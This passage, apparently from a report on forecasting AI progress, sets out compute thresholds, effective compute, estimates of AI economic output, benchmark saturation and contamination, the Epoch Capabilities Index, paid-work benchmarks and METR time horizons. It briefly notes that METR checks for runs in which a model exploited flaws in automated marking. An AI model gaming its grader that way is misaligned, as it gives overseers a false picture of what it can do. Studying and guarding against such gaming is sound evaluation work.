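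years to threshold = log(threshold ÷ current training compute) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

Early forecasters based their thresholds for computing power on biology. In a 1998 article, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the retina and scaled it up to the whole human brain, which gave about 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and they did so roughly on schedule, but speed alone didn't give them human abilities.

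In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. The estimates ranged from about 10^24 operations, roughly what a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10^41, a guess at the computation it took for evolution to produce brains. If training computation grows fivefold a year, it takes about 24 years to cross that range. Grok 4's training used 500 times the lowest estimate without transforming the economy, though Cotra had given that estimate little weight.

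Forecasters relied on biological thresholds for computing power when AI systems did too little useful work to extrapolate from. Researchers can now test models on real tasks, so these thresholds are mainly of historical interest.

### Effective compute

A fixed threshold also assumes fixed algorithms. Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation, so forecasters often use

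effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic multiplier

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year, so algorithms become about three times as efficient. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this means effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, crossing Cotra's range would take 14 years instead of 24.

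Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because algorithms and compute have improved together. Whitfill and colleagues separate them using the relationship they found within model families:

log growth in algorithms = (log growth in time horizon ÷ elasticity) − log growth in training compute

They estimate that the elasticity, the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, is about 0.45. They also estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, which is close to Ho's figure, but their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

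The interval is wide partly because small changes in the elasticity have large effects. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months and training compute grows fourfold a year. An elasticity of 0.45 then implies that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year. The figure rises to 7.4 times with an elasticity of 0.35 and falls to 2.2 times with one of 0.55.

Estimates also vary with the definition of performance. Ho's team studied how well models predict text, while Whitfill and colleagues used the time horizon, which also reflects improvements that developers make after the initial training. METR more recently estimated that time horizons have grown 6.9-fold a year since 2023. With fivefold annual growth in training compute and an elasticity of 0.45, the formula would imply a 15-fold annual gain from algorithms. Algorithms may have improved that fast, but time horizons could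 also have grown for reasons the formula leaves out, such as models using more computation on each task.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay longer time horizons. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. More compute therefore lengthens the time horizon by allowing both larger training runs and more experiments. They also assume that developers divide compute between training and experiments in constant proportions.

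Time horizons and compute both grew at fairly steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Under these assumptions,

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

where all growth rates are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

They applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–30 rate after 2030 and that computation per dollar would keep improving at its historical pace. Under these assumptions, a one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years.

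More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the wait for them falls in the slow period. For example, if growth halves two years from now, a milestone due in three years arrives one year late, while one due in ten years arrives eight years late. Diminishing returns to training compute would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the levelling-off in their data, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success rose from two years to seven.

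The delays are more useful than the dates, since METR's newer data already put month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028 if the trend continues. But the result depends heavily on the model, because the steady growth of both compute and the time horizon over the same six years can't establish that one drives the other. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving compute growth still cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

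AI systems that do AI research could matter much more than the model allows, because it rules out a feedback loop in which they speed up research without more compute. If AI's help with research explains why Anthropic has advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, slower compute growth would delay progress less than the model predicts.

### From compute to an estimate of AI output

Some economists use compute to estimate how much AI the economy produces. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, began with the electricity that AI data centres use in the United States. They used the power needs and speed of each type of chip to calculate how many hours the chips ran and how much computation they did. They then multiplied the hours by rental prices to get spending on compute, which is what the chips would have cost to rent and may differ from what customers paid for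 AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Raw capacity, in H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in quality-adjusted output | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Spending grew by a little over 140% a year. Raw capacity grew faster, by more than 210% a year, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. The rest of the growth comes from adjusting for quality. Data on how companies divide their chips between training and running models are scarce, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed that each uses half the compute.

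For running models, they used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They sorted models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracked the cheapest model in each tier. Prices per token fell by about 97% a year. But models' answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of comparable output fell by only about 94% (16-fold) a year. For training, they used Ho's estimate of algorithmic progress.

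The table below splits growth in 2024 into factors that multiply together. The second row is the growth in raw capacity divided by the growth in spending.

| Factor | Running models | Training models |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| More computation per dollar | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Remaining quality adjustment | 12.5 | 2.83 |
| Total | 39 | 8.8 |

On a logarithmic scale, the remaining quality adjustment accounts for 69% of growth for running models and 48% for training them. Better chips account for 7% and 11%, respectively.

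The 2,290% figure also depends on how Korinek and McKelvey combine the two columns. They take a simple average of 3,798% for running models and 782% for training them. The Fisher formula, which the US national accounts use and which Korinek and McKelvey use elsewhere in the paper, would give about 1,750% from the same inputs. A weighted average would give about 3,000% if three quarters of compute is assumed to go to running models, and about 1,500% if one quarter is.

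### Capacity, output or value

The figures for spending and chips measure capacity in use. Korinek and McKelvey adjust them for quality to estimate output, but for training, the adjusted figure is effective compute. If a better algorithm cuts the computation needed for a model to a third, the same training run counts as three times as much investment. That investment is still an input, and the resulting model might earn a great deal or nothing.

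The adjustment for running models is closer to a measure of output, but like Roodman and Bye's series it follows only the cheapest models. Zhu's broader index fell by about 40% a year. If it were used as the deflator, output from running models would have grown by about 300% in 2025 instead of 3,754%. The method also assumes that sellers' profit margins stayed constant. If sellers cut their margins, prices fell faster than costs, and the estimate overstates how much output each dollar of compute produced.

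Neither version measures value. Economist Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, applies the objection about diminishing value to this estimate, arguing that a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output doesn't mean the value to users rose by 2,000%.

Prices support this objection. If people keep buying AI until the last unit is worth only its price, then after a 94% fall in price, the last unit they buy is worth 94% less to them. The total benefit may still have grown faster than spending, but data on compute can't show by how much. Epoch AI finds that token use is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than the capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size. Demand is clearly not saturated, but some of those tokens may be worth very little to users.

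Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as a separate country that imports electricity and labour. In current dollars, it rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. At 2023 quality-adjusted prices, the 2025 figure is $31 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces. It is this large because quality-adjusted prices collapsed, but few people would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains in AI had passed directly into final goods and services. They treat this as an upper bound and acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain.

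Their main proposal is a satellite account, a set of statistics alongside the national accounts that would combine AI activity now scattered across cloud computing, software and professional services. It would include free chatbots because it would start from computing use rather than revenue. A finance ministry could use it to estimate how much a tax on AI would raise, or how soon automation might reduce wage tax revenue. They don't claim that errors in measuring AI noticeably distort GDP today.

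Korinek and McKelvey want statisticians to start early because changes to national accounts are slow. Counting research as investment, for example, took decades from proposal to implementation. They also expect that if AI becomes a close substitute for workers, buyers would compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models. Prices might then stop falling so quickly, and growth in capacity could translate more directly into GDP.

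A satellite account would be useful even without the 2,000% figure, because it could report spending and raw capacity, which take fewer assumptions to estimate, although even these estimates are rough. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey used chip sales to estimate global spending on AI compute. It grew by 166% in 2025, fairly close to their US figure of 142%, but for 2024 the global estimate was 291%, twice the US figure. Better estimates would require AI companies to report their profit margins and how they divide their chips between training and running models.

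## Benchmark scores as a measure

Benchmarks test what AI models can do, rather than how much computing power developers put into them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right.

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. Each comes from a bug that a user reported and a programmer later fixed. The model is given the bug report and the original code, and has to fix the bug. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

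OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those they considered faulty. Developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a leading model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to do the same.

### Why single benchmarks wear out

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to level off even if models keep improving. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures this saturation by the spread of scores among models from the same period. As the spread approaches zero, the benchmark stops distinguishing between those models.

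Benchmarks can saturate quickly. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult maths problems, among the hardest tests in its data. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4. Benchmarks can be equally uninformative when they are too hard for the models being compared. OpenAI's GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would have scored 0% on FrontierMath.

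Scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to be levelling off well below 100%, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the problems were responsible, using 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

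The most common fault was tests that rejected correct solutions. One problem's tests required a function with a particular name, which the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for fixes that the description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the practical ceiling. The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so the rest may contain more faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%.

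Some models nevertheless solved problems that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and roughly when the project's developers had added it. This suggests contamination, since the projects' code and release notes are public and probably appear in the training data. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

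OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. This is strong evidence that contamination was widespread, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it.

Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that lets models read and edit files, the computing environment, and the limits on how much text a model could process. The same models then scored significantly higher. A forecaster who combined the old and new results would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress in AI.

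### Joining benchmarks into one index

Researchers can build a longer series by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method that Ho and colleagues adapted from educational testing, where statisticians use it to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

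This gives an S-shaped curve of score against capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, so a benchmark with a steep slope saturates soon after models begin to do well on it.

The invented example below has two tests, both with a slope of 0.1. Models A and C have no test in common.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
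|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 130 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| C | Not taken | 50% | 150 |

Models A and C can be compared through model B, which took both tests. On the easy test, B scored 73% and A scored 50%, which puts B 10 points above A on the common scale. On the hard test, C scored 50% and B scored 27%, which puts C 10 points above B. C is therefore 20 points above A.

With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

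The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two values fix the scale for every other score.

The index has risen faster since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the reasoning models that set a record on release and another to the earlier record-setters, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier models.

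The trend line for reasoning models, extended to mid-November 2026, reaches 168, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 that month on a chart by Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's scores. One model at the edge of the interval is weak evidence of another acceleration, especially since scores on the scale have shifted. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results, and GPT-4, which scored 126 in the September data, scores 122 on Globaia's chart. If the two reference models kept their values, the recalculation doubled GPT-4's distance below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

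The break in 2024 could also partly reflect a change in the tests. Researchers were publishing many new maths and coding benchmarks around the time reasoning models appeared, and these models are particularly good at both subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* acknowledges that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are hard to verify.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra scores of 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, the 6-point gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but reaches 167 in software engineering, so a forecaster interested in programming jobs would rank it above GPT-6 Astra.

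The Epoch Capabilities Index gives more weight to benchmarks that better distinguish models, whether or not anyone pays for the work they test, whereas a price index gives more weight to goods on which people spend more. Developers can also train models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

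### The problem of units

Forecasters often want to know whether progress is steady, accelerating or slowing, but the answer depends on the scale. Suppose the three models in the example came out a year apart. The formula gives their scores on the tests they didn't take. The last row starts from an assumed time horizon of one hour and doubles it for every 5 index points, following Epoch AI's early rule of thumb.

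| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 130 | 140 | 150 | Steady |
| Easy test | 50% | 73% | 88% | Slowing |
| Hard test | 12% | 27% | 50% | Accelerating |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | Accelerating |

The models rank in the same order in every row because the changes of scale preserve order. Those changes can still alter the shape of the trend, which depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

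Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain is in theory equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, on which a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as one from 73% to 88%. Other curves are also plausible, such as a Gompertz curve, which approaches its upper limit more gradually than its lower one. If the true relationship followed that curve, the step from B to C would be larger than the step from A to B, by 14% on the easy test and 33% on the hard test. The steady trend in the first row would then be a mild acceleration.

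These differences are small compared with the change from 6 to 14 points a year, so the choice between these two curves probably doesn't explain the break in 2024. But neither curve measures what a point is worth to an employer, and Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. So if the index rises twice as fast, AI's effect on the economy won't necessarily grow twice as fast.

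### Whether cheaper models catch up

The choice of scale also affects whether cheaper models appear to catch up with the leaders. If cheaper models do catch up, many companies will be able to sell capable AI, and competition should push its price down. Otherwise, the few developers that can afford the largest models may keep their advantage.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argued that models trained on a fixed budget would eventually catch up, on several common measures, with models whose training budgets grow exponentially. A developer that spends the same amount every year still benefits from better chips and algorithms, so its models improve, though more slowly than those of a rival that keeps spending more.

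The researchers behind that argument co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shows that the argument depends on the measure used. In the invented example below, the leader's error rate falls tenfold every two years and the follower's every four. The last column compares their "nines" of reliability, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of the error rate.

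| Year | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap in success rate | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 3.2% | 2.2 points | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 1 |
| 8 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 2 |

Measured by success rate, the follower falls behind and then almost catches up. Measured in nines, it falls further behind every year.

Fogelson and colleagues prove a general rule for measures that rise smoothly with computing power. The gap between two developers always eventually closes if the measure has an upper limit. Without a limit, under mild conditions, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(compute)). This is the threshold because when two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the logarithm of one's compute eventually becomes a constant multiple of the other's. Taking the logarithm again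 turns that constant multiple into a constant gap. The number of nines grows roughly in line with log(compute), which is faster than log(log(compute)), so the leader's advantage keeps growing.

Both measures describe the same models, and which measure to use depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues contrast two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once models are right 99.9% of the time, this engineer has little reason to pay for a better one. The other wants to leave the system working alone for as long as possible, so every drop in the error rate is useful.

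Computer chess is an example of the first case. The best chess programs are still improving, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. People who only want a program that beats human players don't need the best one.

The theorem concerns the long run and doesn't establish when the gap will close. Fogelson and colleagues use a published relationship between training compute and performance to estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate implied by the estimates in the previous section, each halving takes about 20 months. Their argument also assumes that improvements in chips and algorithms eventually reach every developer, though leading companies could slow the others down by keeping their methods secret.

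Most benchmarks can't measure high reliability. On a test with 500 problems, a model that is right 99.9% of the time would make half an error on average, so it would often get the same score as a model that is never wrong. When 16% of the problems are faulty, the last few points of the score are even less informative.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Several newer benchmarks use tasks that people are paid to do, and OpenAI's GDPval is one of the broadest. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPval as having 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Specialists in each field write the tasks privately, which reduces the risk of contamination, and trained reviewers judge the finished work as a whole. In the first results, from 2025, AI beat human experts more than half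 the time in some occupations.

More recent figures use a different scale. *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), a compilation of published results, lists ratings from a version called GDPval-AA. As with chess ratings, the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one model's work will be judged better than the other's. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 163 points, which under the standard chess formula means its work would be judged better in about 72% of comparisons. The ratings compare models with one another but don't measure how often any model's work beats a professional's.

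The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it as at least equally good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in 2025. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, met it on 15.8%.

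The size of that improvement again depends on the scale. The success rate rose more than sixfold, while the failure rate fell by only 14%, from 97.5% to 84.2%. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gain is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 88%. The newer models also had better supporting software, which accounted for some of the improvement.

The table compares three models that appear in all three sets of results.

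| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | GDPval-AA rating | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 1,932 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1,890 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 1,769 | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the general index, though the difference is well within the margin of error, and lower on both tests of paid work. The gaps between models vary more across benchmarks than the rankings do. Claude Fable 5 completes almost twice as many freelance projects as Claude Opus 4.8, but its lead on GDPval-AA implies it would win only about 56% of direct comparisons between the two.

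### Why tasks and projects give different results

A forecaster who saw only the first GDPval results might have concluded that AI was about to replace many professionals, whereas the first Remote Labor Index results suggested that it could replace hardly any freelancers. Somerstep and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to each team creating its own tasks.

Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve drawings, video, sound or three-dimensional models, whereas GDPval's tasks come from the industries that contribute most to economic output. Evaluators also judge the work by different standards. GDPval's win rate for an occupation averages over many tasks, and a model can win a comparison with work that still has faults. In the Remote Labor Index, a project that is mostly right gets no credit if a client would reject it.

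The length of the work probably matters too. Suppose a project has five parts, each as hard as a typical short task, and a model has a 50% chance of doing each part acceptably. If the client needs all five and the model's failures are independent, it will complete only about 3% of projects. Real projects are less tidy, but a model that succeeds on about half of short tasks can still fail on nearly all projects.

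Somerstep and colleagues found a similar gap between partial and complete success in their own benchmark. They used O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, to generate almost 5,000 workplace scenarios across nine occupations. The AI model Kimi K2.5 averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps, but made only about 60% of the required software calls correctly. Few scenarios scored highly on every criterion. The evidence is limited because Kimi also wrote the scenarios and simulated the software, and AI marked the results.

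Benchmark designers also disagree about which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of national output, as GDPval does. They expect AI's effects to concentrate in fields where the most capable models are worth their high price. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

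That choice makes sense for forecasting the revenue of leading AI developers but is less suitable for forecasting total output. If weak links limit growth, forecasters need to know whether AI is reaching the least promising industries, and a benchmark that leaves those industries out can't show this.

### Whether these scores predict automation

The best argument for benchmarks is that they can reveal a new ability before many people use it. In its August 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI links the success of ChatGPT to AI becoming able to hold a reasonable conversation about almost anything, and the later success of coding agents to AI becoming able to attempt almost any programming task. A good benchmark for the next such ability would give forecasters early warning.

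The newsletter's author suggests that fast, reliable use of ordinary computer programs might come next, since many people still use AI only through chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the new model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Cutting the time almost in half may matter more than the seven-point gain to someone deciding whether to use the model.

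The main objection is that a benchmark's designers have to specify the job before the test begins. An employee often has to work out what a manager wants, find information that nobody has written down, and coordinate with colleagues who are changing the plan. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include more of this than short tasks do, but they are still easier to separate from the rest of a business than most jobs. Even a high score on the index would therefore be weak evidence that AI can do work that depends on knowing an organisation well.

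Epoch AI tested the objection on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use the same kinds of tools as employees, and Epoch AI judged them by the standards it applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

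In November 2026, a follow-up covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can therefore have a record score on the index and still do work that an employer would not accept from its staff. The result comes from one small research organisation, so it can't show how models would perform in a hospital or a bank.

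Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Designers tend to base a test's difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what a job requires. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. A given score may therefore not correspond to a given amount of automation. Scores may still be useful, since models have also improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, where success requires a finished project.

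Researchers can make tests less tidy by leaving essential information out of the request. Somerstep and colleagues produced about 3,200 such scenarios, each with a simulated user who could supply what was missing. The model Kimi most often asked for only some of it. Talking to the user helped Kimi follow the right steps but made its software calls less accurate and its claims less well supported.

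However, more realistic tests are harder to turn into a long series. In the most realistic example Epoch AI mentions, an AI agent owns and runs a real café. The experiment covers suppliers, customers and unclear goals, but nobody can give the next model the same café under the same conditions. Epoch AI expects more tests of this kind to take the form of repeated case studies, from which forecasters would learn more about whether AI can do a job but less about how fast it is improving.

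## The length of task an AI can complete

A benchmark score such as 60% is hard to relate to a job, because employers don't pay people to answer sets of questions. METR's time horizon instead describes ability in hours of human work. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can run on its own.

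### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times and ignores the failures. If two people succeed, one in four hours and one in nine, the task counts as six hours long (the square root of 4 × 9), even if two others tried and gave up. Fithian, working with Drew Nguyen, reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human timing, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

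METR then gives each model the same instructions and runs it six times on every task. A program marks the results, and reviewers check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the marking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The constant a is higher for more capable models, and b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The ratio p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. The odds are 1 when p is 50% and 4 when p is 80%. At odds of 1 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b).

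Suppose a model has a = 4.79 and b = 0.69, with time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is then two hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0.5 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap was somewhat wider for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR originally reported a GPT-5 horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (quoted by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). The first is 5.5 times the second, or about two and a half doublings. METR finds similar trends at both success levels, so at the 131-day doubling time, a forecaster who requires 80% success would date each milestone about eleven months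 later than one who requires 50%.

Many employers would want a success rate closer to 99%. On the curve in the table, the 99% horizon is 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

An AI with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Across all the AI systems in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on a task gave the same result every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An employer who reruns a model after it fails a task will often get another failure.

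### From an hour to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced the method in March 2025. The leading model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended the trend and predicted that, in under five years, AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

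| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

GPT-5's horizon is longer in the table than in METR's original report because METR revised its tasks in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

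The revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of these under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. There were also too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

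By June, METR could no longer set an upper limit on the length of task AI could complete. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* describes running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR concluded that the result was consistent with the existing trend, but that it would need more hard tasks to measure the model's capability.

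Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and four attempts cost $32,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to take part, since some would have to leave their jobs.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues released an update with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

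Forecasters who used the time horizon had expected slower progress. Lee's extrapolation in April put week-long tasks in 2027. In January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative.

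The faster of METR's two trends would have given a more accurate forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Doubling every 131 days gives 37 hours a year later, while doubling every 196 days gives 19. This test is imperfect because part of the increase could again come from the change in tasks.

### Why hours don't convert into jobs

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Much of the measure's appeal is that people can relate a week's work to their own jobs more easily than ten points on Epoch AI's index. Transformer notes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

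A 40-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do a full-time employee's 40-hour week of work, even half the time. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task has to be one piece of work that people can't easily split up, such as repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault. An employee's week may be made up entirely of shorter tasks.

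Suppose one employee answers 240 unrelated ten-minute queries a week and another spends the week on a single project. If the curve from the earlier example applied to both jobs, a longer horizon would affect them very differently.

| Model's 50% horizon | Success on a ten-minute query | Success on a week-long project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 2% |
| 40 hours | 99.6% | 50% |

With a one-hour horizon, the model already answers most of the queries correctly but gets about 34 a week wrong. With a 40-hour horizon, it gets about one a week wrong but still fails on half of the projects. The time horizon doesn't show how paid work divides into tasks of different lengths or how much reliability each kind of work requires, and a forecaster would need to know both to predict the effect on employment.

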